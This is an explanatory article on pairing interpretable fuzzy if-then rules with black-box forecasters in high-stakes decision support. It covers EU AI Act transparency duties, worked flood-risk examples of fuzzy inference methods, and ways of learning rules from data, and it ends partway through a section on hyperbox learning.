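# Interpretable fuzzy decision rules beside black-box forecasters in high-stakes decision support

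## Why put written rules beside a forecaster that already predicts well?

A fuzzy decision rule is an if-then statement whose conditions can be partly true. A rule from international relations might read, "If two states are close together and trade little with each other, then the risk of a dispute between them is high." Some pairs of states fit "trade little" completely or not at all, but many fit it partly, and the rule carries more weight the better its conditions fit. An analyst can read the rule, compare it with what they know about the two countries, and disagree with it.

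Some researchers propose placing a collection of such rules beside a second model that does the forecasting. That model is typically a black-box forecaster, meaning one whose computation a person cannot follow from input to output. The usual example is a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple adjustable units. Another is a large ensemble of decision trees, which pools the answers of hundreds of branching questionnaires. Such a model need not be secret, and its owner can print out every number in it. But in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) trace the opacity of deep neural networks to their hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and nobody could learn from a printout that long why the model made a particular forecast.

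The proposal concerns high-stakes decision support, in which software provides forecasts to an expert who makes and answers for decisions where errors do serious harm. The expert might be a physician considering an operation, a grid operator, or a diplomat watching a border. Even a very good forecaster is sometimes wrong, and a probability alone gives the expert little help in working out when.

### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

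Interpretability is the degree to which a specified person can follow, predict and check what a model does. The person must be specified because a model that is clear to a statistician may be opaque to a diplomat, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability for this reason. They also recognise several levels of transparency: a person may be able to work through the whole model by hand, make sense of each part separately, or at least understand the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. A handful of short rules can meet even the most demanding level, because a person can work through them by hand.

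People can understand an interpretable model from its own structure. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) defines such a model as one that needs no approximation or explanation method added later. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training, that explains a model's output. One common kind, feature attribution, divides the credit for a forecast among the inputs, so a diplomat might learn that falling trade contributed most to a warning. Another is the surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the black box.

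Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say an explanation should be both an accurate proxy for the model and comprehensible to people. An explanation can be clear and still be wrong about the model, which is why *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) treats faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning separately from the explanation's complexity.

Fuzzy rules that make their own forecasts are an interpretable model, while fuzzy rules that imitate a neural network are a post-hoc explanation of it. The two may look the same on the screen, but the expert learns how the rules reach a forecast from the first kind and, if the imitation is good, learns something about the network from the second.

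### Marwala's case for hybrid systems

Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI researcher and the rector of United Nations University, argued for pairing written rules with a forecaster in two articles in the spring of 2026. The first, United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance*, explains why a complex model is useful. Political scientists know that neighbours fight more often, and that trade and democracy can reduce the likelihood of conflict under certain conditions. Yet their strongest statistical models leave much of the behaviour of states unexplained. Marwala attributes this to interactions between the factors. A small step towards democracy may matter very little in one pair of states and a great deal in another, and events in one rivalry influence others. A neural network can pick up these interactions, but models that give each factor a fixed, separate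 contribution will miss them.

The second article, United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower*, describes a drawback of that power: officials cannot question a bare score, so they cannot challenge it, audit it or take ownership of it. When they act on it anyway, Marwala argues, they are outsourcing their judgment. A rule links observable conditions to an expected outcome in words that officials can dispute. For Marwala, a system that puts the chance of conflict at 70% has some use, but it is far more useful if it also shows the reasons for that figure and where the evidence is weakest. Marwala concludes that the most effective early-warning systems will be hybrids, in which complex models find risk at scale and readable models explain that risk in terms an official can act on.

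Marwala would use rough sets as well as fuzzy logic on the readable side. A rough set describes a category, such as pairs of states heading for a dispute, by two limits: the cases that certainly belong to it, given the data, and the wider group that could belong. Marwala regards the region between the limits as the most important output, because analysts can use it to find the cases where the uncertainty is concentrated. Fuzzy sets, by contrast, record how far a condition such as "high tension" holds.

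Both articles are short pieces of advocacy, and neither reports a trial of such a hybrid. The claim that the readable model explains the risk the complex model found also assumes that the two rely on the same things. If developers train them separately, both may flag the same pair of states for unrelated reasons, and the rules would then explain their own forecast but not the neural network's. Marwala, in *Can Deep Learning Predict War, and Should It?*, also recommends surrogate models and feature attribution, which at least try to explain the forecaster itself. The argument also assumes that readable models cannot do the forecasting alone, whereas the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, for one, would use them in place of black boxes in high-stakes work.

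### Four reasons for adding rules

Writers on explainable AI, including Marwala, tend to present the benefits of readable models together. There are at least four separate reasons to want written rules, and a set of rules can satisfy one but not another. For example, the rules beside a conflict forecaster might include "if peacekeepers patrol the border, then the risk of a dispute is high."

An expert might first want to check the model against knowledge in the field. A regional specialist who reads the peacekeeper rule could confirm that it reflects a real regularity, or could notice that it comes from how one data source codes events. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note more generally that understanding a system can help people correct its deficiencies, including bias in the training data. The check succeeds if experts who see the rules find faults they would have missed with only the forecasts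 and accuracy figures, and if repairing those faults improves forecasts on new cases. However, a specialist who strikes out every unfamiliar rule will discard sound discoveries along with the errors. Checking the rules can also reveal faults in the forecaster only where the rules describe how it works.

A rule can forecast well without identifying a cause. Peacekeepers go where fighting is likely, so a rule that predicts conflict from their presence could forecast very well and still mislead a government into sending them home. Marwala similarly warns that a model that forecasts conflict from rising commodity prices, falling domestic product and online polarisation cannot distinguish cause from coincidence without additional structure. Marwala recommends causal inference, counterfactual analysis and experimental design. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues claim too much when they suggest that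 interpretability can act as insurance that a truthful causality underlies a model's reasoning. Reading a model reveals which variables it uses, and can expose an absurd one, but does not reveal whether changing a variable would change the outcome. A rule succeeds as a causal claim when someone alters its condition, or finds cases where unrelated events altered it, and the outcome shifts as the claim predicts.

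Another possible reason to add written rules is to increase trust in the forecaster. Marwala calls trust the precondition for everything else in conflict prevention, but also wants governance that prevents overreliance, and these aims can conflict. An institution should aim for appropriate reliance rather than trust for its own sake, which means following a forecast when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. A fair test would compare experts who see the forecast and the rules with experts who see only the forecast, and count separately how often each group follows right forecasts and wrong ones. If the rules raise both figures, they have made the experts more compliant without making them better at telling good forecasts from bad. A questionnaire about how much users trust the system would not show whether they had become better at this.

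The last reason for written rules is to keep a record for later audit. After a failed warning, investigators will want to know who created the model, what data and assumptions went into it, and how its developers measured its performance over time. Marwala puts these questions to any institution that uses such systems. A log of the rules that applied in a case, with the degree to which each one held, could add the grounds for the warning at the time. The log succeeds if an outsider can use it months later to reproduce the output and find the rule or input at fault. Reproducing the output doesn't in itself require readable rules, because an auditor with the stored inputs and the right version of a neural network can rerun it and get the same number. Rules might add the reason for that number, again provided that they track the forecaster. Even a complete log may have gone unread at the time,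 so its success in an audit is no evidence that the rules helped with trust.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its main duties for decision support to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as credit scoring, sorting job applications, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. It also gives opacity as a reason for regulation, because it is difficult to assess whether a job applicant or benefit claimant was unfairly disadvantaged when nobody can find out why a system reached its decision.

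Providers, which develop a system or have it developed, are mainly responsible for its transparency. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires them to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Under *Article 86*, people can, with some exceptions, demand a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer's decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements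 of the decision.

The EU AI Act does not require an interpretable model. Article 13 requires information about a system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable", and Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools and methods available, which suggests that the law allows models that need such tools. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) also concluded, in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, that the proposed law neither required explainable-AI techniques nor banned black-box systems.

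Other papers read the Act more strongly. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes it as mandating explainability for high-risk systems, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) reads it as preferring transparency by design to post-hoc explanation. The second reading has some support because Article 13 governs how providers design their systems. But a provider can design a system with explanation tools built in, and the article's standard is based on what deployers can do with the output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) stays closer to the wording by treating usable explanations as the aim of Article 13. It also suggests that deployers could build their Article 86 explanations from material supplied by providers. The Act therefore requires usable information, and fuzzy rules are one possible way to provide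 it.

As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk requirements through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The standards are still late, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records only one as published,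 on quality management.

Article 86 was not postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as its date of application. The right to an explanation therefore already exists in law. It is less clear how much a claimant can get from it before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed.

The Act's duties match three of the four reasons for adding rules fairly well. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, which is a form of checking, and to resist automation bias. Where relevant, providers must also describe how deployers can collect and interpret the system's logs. None of the three articles addresses whether a model has found causes. The Act has little bearing on conflict forecasting, because Annex III does not list the prediction of disputes between states and Article 2 exempts systems that serve exclusively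 military, defence or national security purposes. A foreign ministry that places rules beside its forecaster probably does so because it expects them to be useful, not because the law requires it.

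## How does a fuzzy rule turn measurements into a conclusion?

A fuzzy rule system takes ordinary measurements, works out how well each one fits the words in its rules, and combines the results into a conclusion. A flood warning makes a simpler example than a warning of war, because people agree on how to measure rain but not on how to measure tension between states. Suppose that 64 mm of rain fell on a river catchment in the past day, and that the soil already holds 82% of the water it can take. A duty officer has a system with two rules:

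- If the rain is heavy and the soil is wet, then the flood risk is high.
- If the rain is not heavy or the soil is not wet, then the flood risk is low.

The thresholds and risk values that follow are illustrative. A real agency would take them from its hydrologists and its flood records.

### Fuzzy sets and their labels

If the agency defined heavy rain as 60 mm or more, two almost identical days, one with 59 mm and one with 61 mm, could produce opposite warnings. People don't use the word "heavy" with such a sharp cutoff. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) handles such words by letting things belong to a set by degrees, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. An ordinary set is the special case in which every degree is either 0 or 1.

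A membership function is the curve that turns a measured value into a degree of membership in a set. In one of Zadeh's examples, the set of numbers much greater than 1, the number 5 has a degree of 0.01, 10 has 0.2, 100 has 0.95 and 500 has 1. Zadeh called such a description "precise, albeit subjective". Everyone who uses the curve will get the same degree for 10, but someone else could reasonably have drawn a different curve.

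In the flood system, the curve for "heavy rain" stays at 0 up to 40 mm, climbs in a straight line and reaches 1 at 80 mm. The curve for "wet soil" climbs in the same way from 0 at 50% to 1 at 90%. The measurements therefore become:

- heavy rain: (64 − 40) / 40 = 0.6
- wet soil: (82 − 50) / 40 = 0.8

Engineers call this step fuzzification. It removes the abrupt cutoff at 60 mm, so 59 mm is now heavy to degree 0.475 and 61 mm to degree 0.525.

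The word "heavy" is a linguistic label, the name a developer gives to a fuzzy set. The computer uses only the curve, so renaming the set "A" would not change any output. But the officer may see only the word. An officer who thinks of 100 mm as heavy will assume the high-risk rule applies to fewer days than it does, so a screen that shows the rules should probably show the curves as well.

### From conditions to a number

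Each rule has two conditions, and the system needs a single degree for the pair. Zadeh defined the basic operations on fuzzy sets so that they agree with ordinary logic whenever all the degrees are 0 or 1. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees (the min operator), "or" takes the larger (the max operator), and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. The result for a whole rule is its firing strength, the degree to which a case meets the rule's conditions:

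- high-risk rule: min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6
- low-risk rule: max(1 − 0.6, 1 − 0.8) = max(0.4, 0.2) = 0.4

These two firing strengths always add up to 1 in this system because "not heavy or not wet" is the exact opposite of "heavy and wet", and Zadeh showed that the usual laws connecting "and", "or" and "not" still hold for fuzzy sets under these definitions. In a larger rule base (the full set of rules in a system), the firing strengths can add up to more or less than 1.

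Both rules apply to some extent, so the system has to combine them. A simple way is to give each conclusion a fixed number, here 0.9 for high risk and 0.1 for low risk, and take an average in which each rule counts in proportion to its firing strength. Teaching material from the University of Rostock's *Fuzzy Systems Identification* sets out this arrangement under the name "singleton model". For the flood system:

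(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.58

The officer sees a risk score of 0.58 and can trace it back through two firing strengths to two measurements and two curves.

Dividing by the total firing strength can hide weak evidence. Suppose the agency deleted the low-risk rule, and only 44 mm of rain fell on saturated soil. The high-risk rule would fire at just 0.1. With no other rule to balance it, the average would be (0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.9, the same score as for 80 mm. Below 40 mm no rule would fire, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. An officer who saw the firing strengths next to the score would notice that the score depended on a rule that barely applied.

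### When wetter soil makes no difference

Suppose the soil reading rises from 82% to 90%, so that the soil is wet to degree 1. The high-risk rule still fires at min(0.6, 1) = 0.6, the low-risk rule still fires at max(0.4, 0) = 0.4, and the score stays at 0.58. The min operator limits a rule to the degree of its weakest condition. Zadeh compared the operation to passing material through two sieves in a row, where the finer mesh alone determines what gets through. Here the rain condition is the finer mesh, so making the soil wetter does not change the score.

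Zadeh also defined a product of fuzzy sets, which multiplies the degrees. The matching "or" adds the two degrees and subtracts their product. With these operators, the high-risk rule fires at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the original readings, the low-risk rule fires at 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.52, and the score is 0.484. When the soil reading is 90%, the score rises to 0.58. The table gives the score at four levels of soil moisture, with the rain held at 64 mm.

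| Soil moisture | Degree of "wet" | Score with min and max | Score with multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 74% | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 82% | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With min and max, the score on this day stops changing once the soil reaches 74%. On a day with 80 mm of rain, however, the same rise from 82% to 90% lifts the score from 0.74 to 0.9. An officer who tried several soil readings only for the first day might wrongly conclude that soil moisture hardly matters in the system.

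Neither min nor multiplication is always better. Min suits conditions where a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Multiplication seems closer to how floods work, because wetter soil absorbs less of the same rain. But it also weakens long rules simply because they are long. Five conditions that each hold to degree 0.8 give a firing strength of 0.8 with min, but only 0.33 with multiplication. The text of a rule is the same with either operator, so an expert who wants to predict how the score will change also needs to know which one the system uses.

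### Mamdani systems

The flood system attaches one number to each conclusion. In a Mamdani system, each conclusion is a fuzzy set, so "high" covers several levels of risk to different degrees. Arai and Watanabe (2012), in *Professor Ebrahim Mamdani Memorial Issue*, credit the engineer with this form of inference and cite two papers, one from 1974 and one written with S. Assilian in 1975. Mamdani and Assilian (1999), in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, describe using an operator's rules of thumb to control a model steam engine automatically. They had set out to study how a person might interact with a learning controller, and found that the written rules, without any learning, worked far better than they had expected.

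*Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, Assilian's 1974 doctoral thesis, gives a fuller account. Assilian had first tried to train controllers on the example of a human operator, with poor results, partly because the operator could state a strategy in words but could not translate it into suitable numerical actions. Assilian then wrote the strategy down as fuzzy rules, starting with eleven for the boiler's heater and eleven for the throttle. One rule, in plain words, was to cut the heat by a large amount if the pressure was far above its target and not returning quickly. Every ten seconds, the controller compared the engine's pressure and speed with their targets and applied the rules. It controlled the engine about as well as a conventional digital controller Assilian had built for comparison.

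A Mamdani system computes firing strengths in the way already described, but it then uses each one to cut off the top of the rule's conclusion. Suppose flood risk has five levels: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. "High" holds to degree 1 at level 0.9 and to degree 0.5 at level 0.7. "Low" holds to degree 1 at level 0.1 and to degree 0.5 at level 0.3. The high-risk rule fires at 0.6, so the system lowers any degree in "high" that is above 0.6 to exactly 0.6, and it does the same to "low" at 0.4. It then keeps the larger degree at each level:

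| Risk level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree after combining the rules | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The system must then reduce this shape to a number, which engineers call defuzzification. Assilian's controller chose the action at the highest peak, or the midpoint if there were two equal peaks or a plateau. For the flood example, this gives a score of 0.9. Another common method takes the centre of gravity, which is the average of the levels weighted by their degrees. This gives 1.05 / 1.9, or about 0.55. The same rules and measurements can therefore produce a severe warning or a middling one, depending on the defuzzification method, which the rules do not specify.

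The peak method also brings back the sudden jump at a threshold. With soil at 82%, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as rainfall passes 60 mm. That may matter little for a steam engine whose controller will take another reading in ten seconds, but it matters more to an officer who must decide once whether to evacuate a town.

Assilian's thesis also contains an early example of repairing a system by reading its rules. The software recorded the combined output shape for each action and the rules that contributed to it. Control of the pressure was poor near the target, and Assilian used the record to trace the fault to three rules. The rule most responsible left the heat unchanged whenever the pressure was close to its target and changing slowly, even if the pressure was drifting away from the target. Assilian rewrote the three rules and added four more. He could do this without rearranging the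 others because the order of the rules did not affect the result.

Assilian also used the shape of the output to find faults, taking a low, flat shape as a sign that no good rule covered the situation and two separate peaks as a sign that rules contradicted each other. The flood output has two peaks even though its rules are consistent, because the day partly fits both of them. Two peaks are therefore a reason to check the rules, but they don't prove that any of them is wrong.

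### Takagi–Sugeno systems

In *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, Takagi and Sugeno (1985) kept each rule's fuzzy conditions but replaced its conclusion with a formula, usually a linear function of the inputs. They explained how to fit such a model to recorded inputs and outputs, and applied the method to a water-cleaning process and a steel-making converter.

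In the flood system, the high-risk rule might become "If the rain is heavy and the soil is wet, then risk = 0.5 + 0.005 × soil moisture in per cent." The low-risk rule could keep its fixed value of 0.1. At 82% soil moisture, the formula gives 0.91 and the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.586. At 90%, the formula gives 0.95 and the average rises to 0.61. The score now rises with soil moisture even though the firing strengths, which still come from min and max, have not changed.

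Each rule in a Takagi–Sugeno system is a small model for one region of the inputs, and the firing strengths blend these models where the regions overlap. According to IEEE's *Takagi-Sugeno model*, such a system can approximate a wide class of smooth nonlinear behaviour as closely as its developer wants, and engineers can still analyse its stability. A textbook chapter, *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems*, describes these systems as more general than Mamdani systems, which they include as special cases, but less intuitive. An officer can dispute "risk is high" from experience, but few officers have an opinion on whether 0.005 is the right coefficient. Researchers disagree about how readable such formulas are.

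The original flood system, with its fixed values of 0.9 and 0.1, falls between the two types because a fixed value is both the simplest possible formula and a fuzzy set with only one point.

### The limits of a hyperbox rule

Writers on fuzzy systems also use "min" and "max" for the edges of a hyperbox, a separate meaning from the smaller or larger of two degrees. A hyperbox rule sets a lowest and a highest value for each input, such as rain between 60 and 90 mm and soil moisture between 70% and 95%. These limits form a rectangle with two inputs, a box with three, and a hyperbox with more. The rule applies fully to any case inside the limits, and less to cases further outside. Davtalab, Cruz and Sabourin (2022), in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection Using Fuzzy Hyperboxes*, trace the idea to Simpson's 1992 work on fuzzy min-max neural networks. In a typical classifier of this kind, each box belongs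 to a class, such as "flood" or "no flood", and a new case gets the class of the box in which it has the highest membership.

The most popular membership function for hyperboxes comes from Gabrys and Bargiela, who published it in 2000. Deshmukh, Gandhi and colleagues (2016), in *Data Centroid Based Multi-Level Fuzzy Min-Max Neural Network*, regard it as the more important part of that work, because it makes membership fall steadily as a case moves away from the box. For a case with inputs xᵢ and a box with lower limits vᵢ and upper limits wᵢ, the membership is:

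b(x) = the smallest, over all inputs i, of min(1 − f(xᵢ − wᵢ, γᵢ), 1 − f(vᵢ − xᵢ, γᵢ))

Here f(r, γ) equals r × γ, except that it is 0 when the product is negative and 1 when the product is greater than 1. The slope γ sets how quickly membership decreases outside the box.

For example, suppose a developer has rescaled an input to run from 0 to 1, with limits of 0.5 and 0.8 and a slope of 4. A new case has a value of 0.45 for this input, and all its other inputs are within their limits.

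- Upper limit: 0.45 − 0.8 is negative, so f is 0 and this part of the formula gives 1.
- Lower limit: 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so this part gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Other inputs: each gives 1, because it lies within its limits.

The smallest of these values is 0.8, so the case belongs to the box to degree 0.8. At this slope, membership reaches 0 when an input is 0.25 outside its limits.

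The formula combines the inputs with the min operator, so it also shows the weakest-condition effect. A case that misses the box by 0.05 on one input gets 0.8, and so does a case that misses by 0.05 on two, although the second is about 40% further from the box in a straight line. Davtalab and colleagues point out this flaw at the corners of the box and propose a function with smoother borders, based on straight-line distance.

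Membership of 1 inside the box also doesn't show where the past cases lay, and they may all have clustered in one corner. Deshmukh and colleagues partly address this by storing the average position of the training cases in each box. When a new case falls in the border region between two boxes, their method can compare its distance from each average instead of relying on membership alone.

The limits of a box are different from the limits on the measurements themselves. *Operational Decision Support in the Presence of Uncertainties* (Arsene, 2011) describes a system for finding leaks in a water network with 34 nodes. Its fuzzy min-max classifier receives estimates of the network's state, each with lower and upper confidence limits that show how far the estimate could be from the truth because of meter errors. The limits of a box define which values the rule covers, and they would not change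 if every meter were perfect.

### Interval type-2 fuzzy sets

An ordinary membership function gives each measurement exactly one degree, but a word like "heavy" is not that precise, and two hydrologists could easily disagree about where the curve should start. An interval type-2 fuzzy set allows for this by using a lower and an upper curve, which give each measurement a range of possible degrees. Some writers call these curves the minimum and maximum membership, which adds to the confusion with the operators and boxes that share those terms.

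Suppose the more cautious hydrologist starts the "heavy rain" curve at 32 mm and ends it at 72 mm, while the other uses 48 mm and 88 mm. At 64 mm, the upper curve gives (64 − 32) / 40 = 0.8 and the lower gives (64 − 48) / 40 = 0.4. If both agree that the soil is wet to degree 0.8, the high-risk rule fires between min(0.4, 0.8) = 0.4 and min(0.8, 0.8) = 0.8, and the low-risk rule fires between 0.2 and 0.6.

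The system can then work out the lowest and highest scores that these ranges allow:

- lowest: (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.42
- highest: (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.74

Many systems then average the two ends, which here gives 0.58 again. An officer who sees only the average gains nothing from the second curve. The range from 0.42 to 0.74 is more useful because it shows how much the score depends on what people mean by "heavy". If the two hydrologists agreed completely, the curves would coincide and the range would shrink to a single number.

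### Why a degree is not a probability

A membership degree measures how well a value fits a description, so a degree of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance, even though probabilities also run from 0 to 1. Zadeh insisted that a fuzzy set is "completely nonstatistical in nature". In the flood example, the rain has already fallen and the gauge shows 64 mm. The 0.6 describes how well 64 mm fits the word "heavy", and it would stay at 0.6 however many times the agency checked the gauge. Assilian draws the same distinction with the steam engine, where a degree of 0.7 describes how well a known state fits the phrase "large pressure error", while a probability of 0.7 might describe the chance that an action will move the engine from one state to another.

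Degrees of membership and probabilities also follow different rules. If "heavy" and "not heavy" were events, the chance of both at once would be zero. With the min operator, 64 mm is "heavy and not heavy" to degree min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4, which is reasonable for a borderline case but impossible for a probability. Degrees of membership can also add up to more than 1, unlike the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives. On Assilian's scale for the steam engine, a pressure error of +5 was "positive big" to degree 0.8 and "positive medium" to degree 0.7. This is valid because one error can fit both descriptions well.

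The agency would also test the two numbers differently. It can check a forecaster's 60% by collecting all the days on which the forecaster gave that figure and seeing whether floods followed on about 60% of them. Counting floods cannot show that 64 mm is heavy to degree 0.6, so the agency can only ask whether the curve matches how its staff use the word "heavy", or whether rules built on the curve give good results.

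The final score of 0.58 is an average of two chosen numbers, weighted by membership degrees, so it is not automatically a probability either. This causes a problem when the rules are used beside a neural network. The network's output may well be an estimate of the chance of a flood, and an officer who sees 0.58 from the rules and 0.45 from the network will naturally compare them. The comparison makes sense only if the developers have checked the rules' scores against past floods and, where necessary, adjusted them so that days with a score near 0.58 flooded about 58% of the time.

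The upper and lower values in this section also do not form a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the actual outcome in a stated share of cases, such as nine in ten. The min and max operators each return a single degree, not a range. The limits of a hyperbox enclose the inputs to which a rule applies, not the outcomes that might follow. The range from 0.42 to 0.74 looks most like a prediction interval, but its width depends on how much two hydrologists disagree over a word. If they agreed, the range would shrink to a single value, but the river would be no easier to predict. To build a prediction interval for the river's level, the agency would need a record of its past forecasts and the levels that followed, to see how large its errors usually are.

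## Where do the rules come from?

Assilian wrote the steam-engine rules by hand from an operator's know-how. Developers still write rules by hand, but they can also extract them from past cases, combine an expert's words with numbers fitted to data, or ask a language model for a draft.

### Rules written by experts

*From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) gives an example from the textile industry. An expert used eight rules to describe how the colour yield of dyed polyester depends on temperature, dyeing time and dye concentration. In the table, "Any" means that the rule has no condition on dyeing time.

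| Rule | Temperature | Time | Dye concentration | Colour yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | very low |
| 2 | medium | any | high | high |
| 3 | high | any | low | medium |
| 4 | low | high | low | very low |
| 5 | high | any | high | very high |
| 6 | medium | low | high | medium |
| 7 | medium | high | high | high |
| 8 | low | low | high | low |

Rules 2 and 6 disagree when the dyeing time is low. A person would probably treat rule 6 as an exception to rule 2, but a standard fuzzy system will not. Rule 6 has all of rule 2's conditions plus one more, so it can never fire more strongly than rule 2, whether the system combines conditions with min or multiplication. If a batch fits every condition completely, both rules fire at 1, and a weighted average lands halfway between "medium" and "high". The table also has no rule for some combinations, such as a medium temperature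 with a low concentration.

The expert's words still leave the developer many choices. The eight rules use twelve labels, counting the five levels of colour yield, and each label needs a membership function. The developer must also choose the operator for "and", the inference method and the defuzzification method, the choices that changed the flood system's score. Hüllermeier notes that these parts interact in complicated ways, which makes it hard to repair a system that gives the wrong output.

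### Clusters and tuned curves

With enough past cases, a program can search for rules that reproduce them. Fitting the rules to a black box's forecasts instead would give a surrogate model. One common approach is to cluster cases that lie close together and turn each cluster into a rule. The cluster's centre and spread set the rule's membership functions. The program then fits a linear formula to the outputs, which gives a Takagi–Sugeno system.

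*Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) uses clustering to derive rules from laboratory data on a desalination process that draws water through a membrane. The rules predict how fast the water flows. The full dataset has 709 samples, and clustering produced 18 rules with an average error of about 8.2%. As printed, only four of the 18 rules are distinct, with one appearing eight times and another six. Each copy counts separately in the weighted average, so deleting the duplicates would change the forecasts.

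Gradient descent can tune rules. The program calculates how a slight change to each number in the system would affect the error, shifts all the numbers in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Neural networks learn the same way, so engineers call the result a neuro-fuzzy model. *HyperANFIS* (2026) describes one trained on 569 samples of breast-mass cells, with 30 measurements for each. Its rules link cancer to larger cell nuclei and irregular outlines, which agrees with established findings. But each printed rule shows only three or four measurements. The omitted ones remain part of the conditions, so a pathologist who worked through a printed rule by hand would not get the model's answer.

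Evolutionary search scores a population of candidate solutions, then combines and randomly alters the best ones to produce the next generation. *NFISIS* (Alves and de Aguiar, 2025) used this method to choose the inputs for solar power forecasts. In its most accurate type of model, the user sets a maximum number of rules. The program divides the range of changes in power output into that many equal intervals, and the past days in each interval define one rule. The evolutionary search then looks for the set of inputs that gives the lowest error.

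In tests on daily forecasts for four Australian solar arrays, one version of the method, with between 13 and 19 rules, narrowly beat the best deep-learning model on two arrays and lost on the other two. Its error on one array was 20.7% of the range of outputs, against 20.8% for deep learning, but on another it was 21.8% against 16.6%.

Alves and de Aguiar print a four-rule model as an example, although the version they scored on that array had 19 rules. Two of the four rules describe almost the same conditions, with average global radiation of 264 in one and 270 in the other and a spread of about 80 or 90 in both. Yet one predicts a fall in output and the other mostly a rise, so an operator could read both and still not know what to expect tomorrow.

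Some methods give each rule its own curves. *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* (2025) adapts the shape of the membership function separately for each rule, so one rule can have sharp borders and another vague ones. This may fit the data better, but the reader then has to check the curves for every rule instead of learning once what each word means.

### Fuzzy trees

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) adapts this method to fuzzy conditions, such as "rain is heavy" or "soil is wet". The program tries every available condition, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and then looks for another to add. Each path through the finished tree becomes a rule.

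The program uses a fuzzy version of Gini impurity to measure how mixed the outcomes are. It calculates each outcome's share of the cases, weighting every case by how well it fits the rule, and subtracts the sum of the squared shares from 1. Suppose the degrees of membership in a flood rule add up to 5 for days with floods and 5 for days without. The impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If adding "soil is wet" leaves totals of 4 and 1, the impurity falls to 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, a gain of 0.18. The program chooses the condition with the largest gain and stops when no gain is large enough. It does not reconsider earlier choices, so it is fast but can miss two conditions that are useful only together.

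Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues compared several methods on ten public datasets, each with between 101 and 7,400 cases. All the fuzzy methods used the labels low, medium and high for continuous inputs. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree | 10.4 | 2.3 | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules from gradient descent | 13.8 | 1.9 | 81.1% |
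| Fuzzy rules from evolutionary search | 7.1 | 2.2 | 76.9% |
| Ordinary tree (CART) | 39.8 | 5.8 | 81.8% |
| Ordinary tree (C4.5) | 131.9 | 8.1 | 83.6% |

The fuzzy tree was as accurate on average as evolutionary search and much faster. With 10,000 cases, it took less than 100 seconds, while evolutionary search took more than 10,000 seconds. However, the tree did poorly on some datasets. On the Pima diabetes dataset it scored 65.1%, the same as a model that predicted no diabetes for everyone would have scored, since 500 of the 768 people in that dataset do not have diabetes.

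### Growing and shrinking hyperboxes

A hyperbox learner goes through the training cases one at a time and stretches boxes to fit them. The developer sets a maximum width, usually written θ. For each case, the program checks whether a box of the same class could stretch to include it without exceeding θ on any input. If so, the box expands; otherwise, the case starts a new box.

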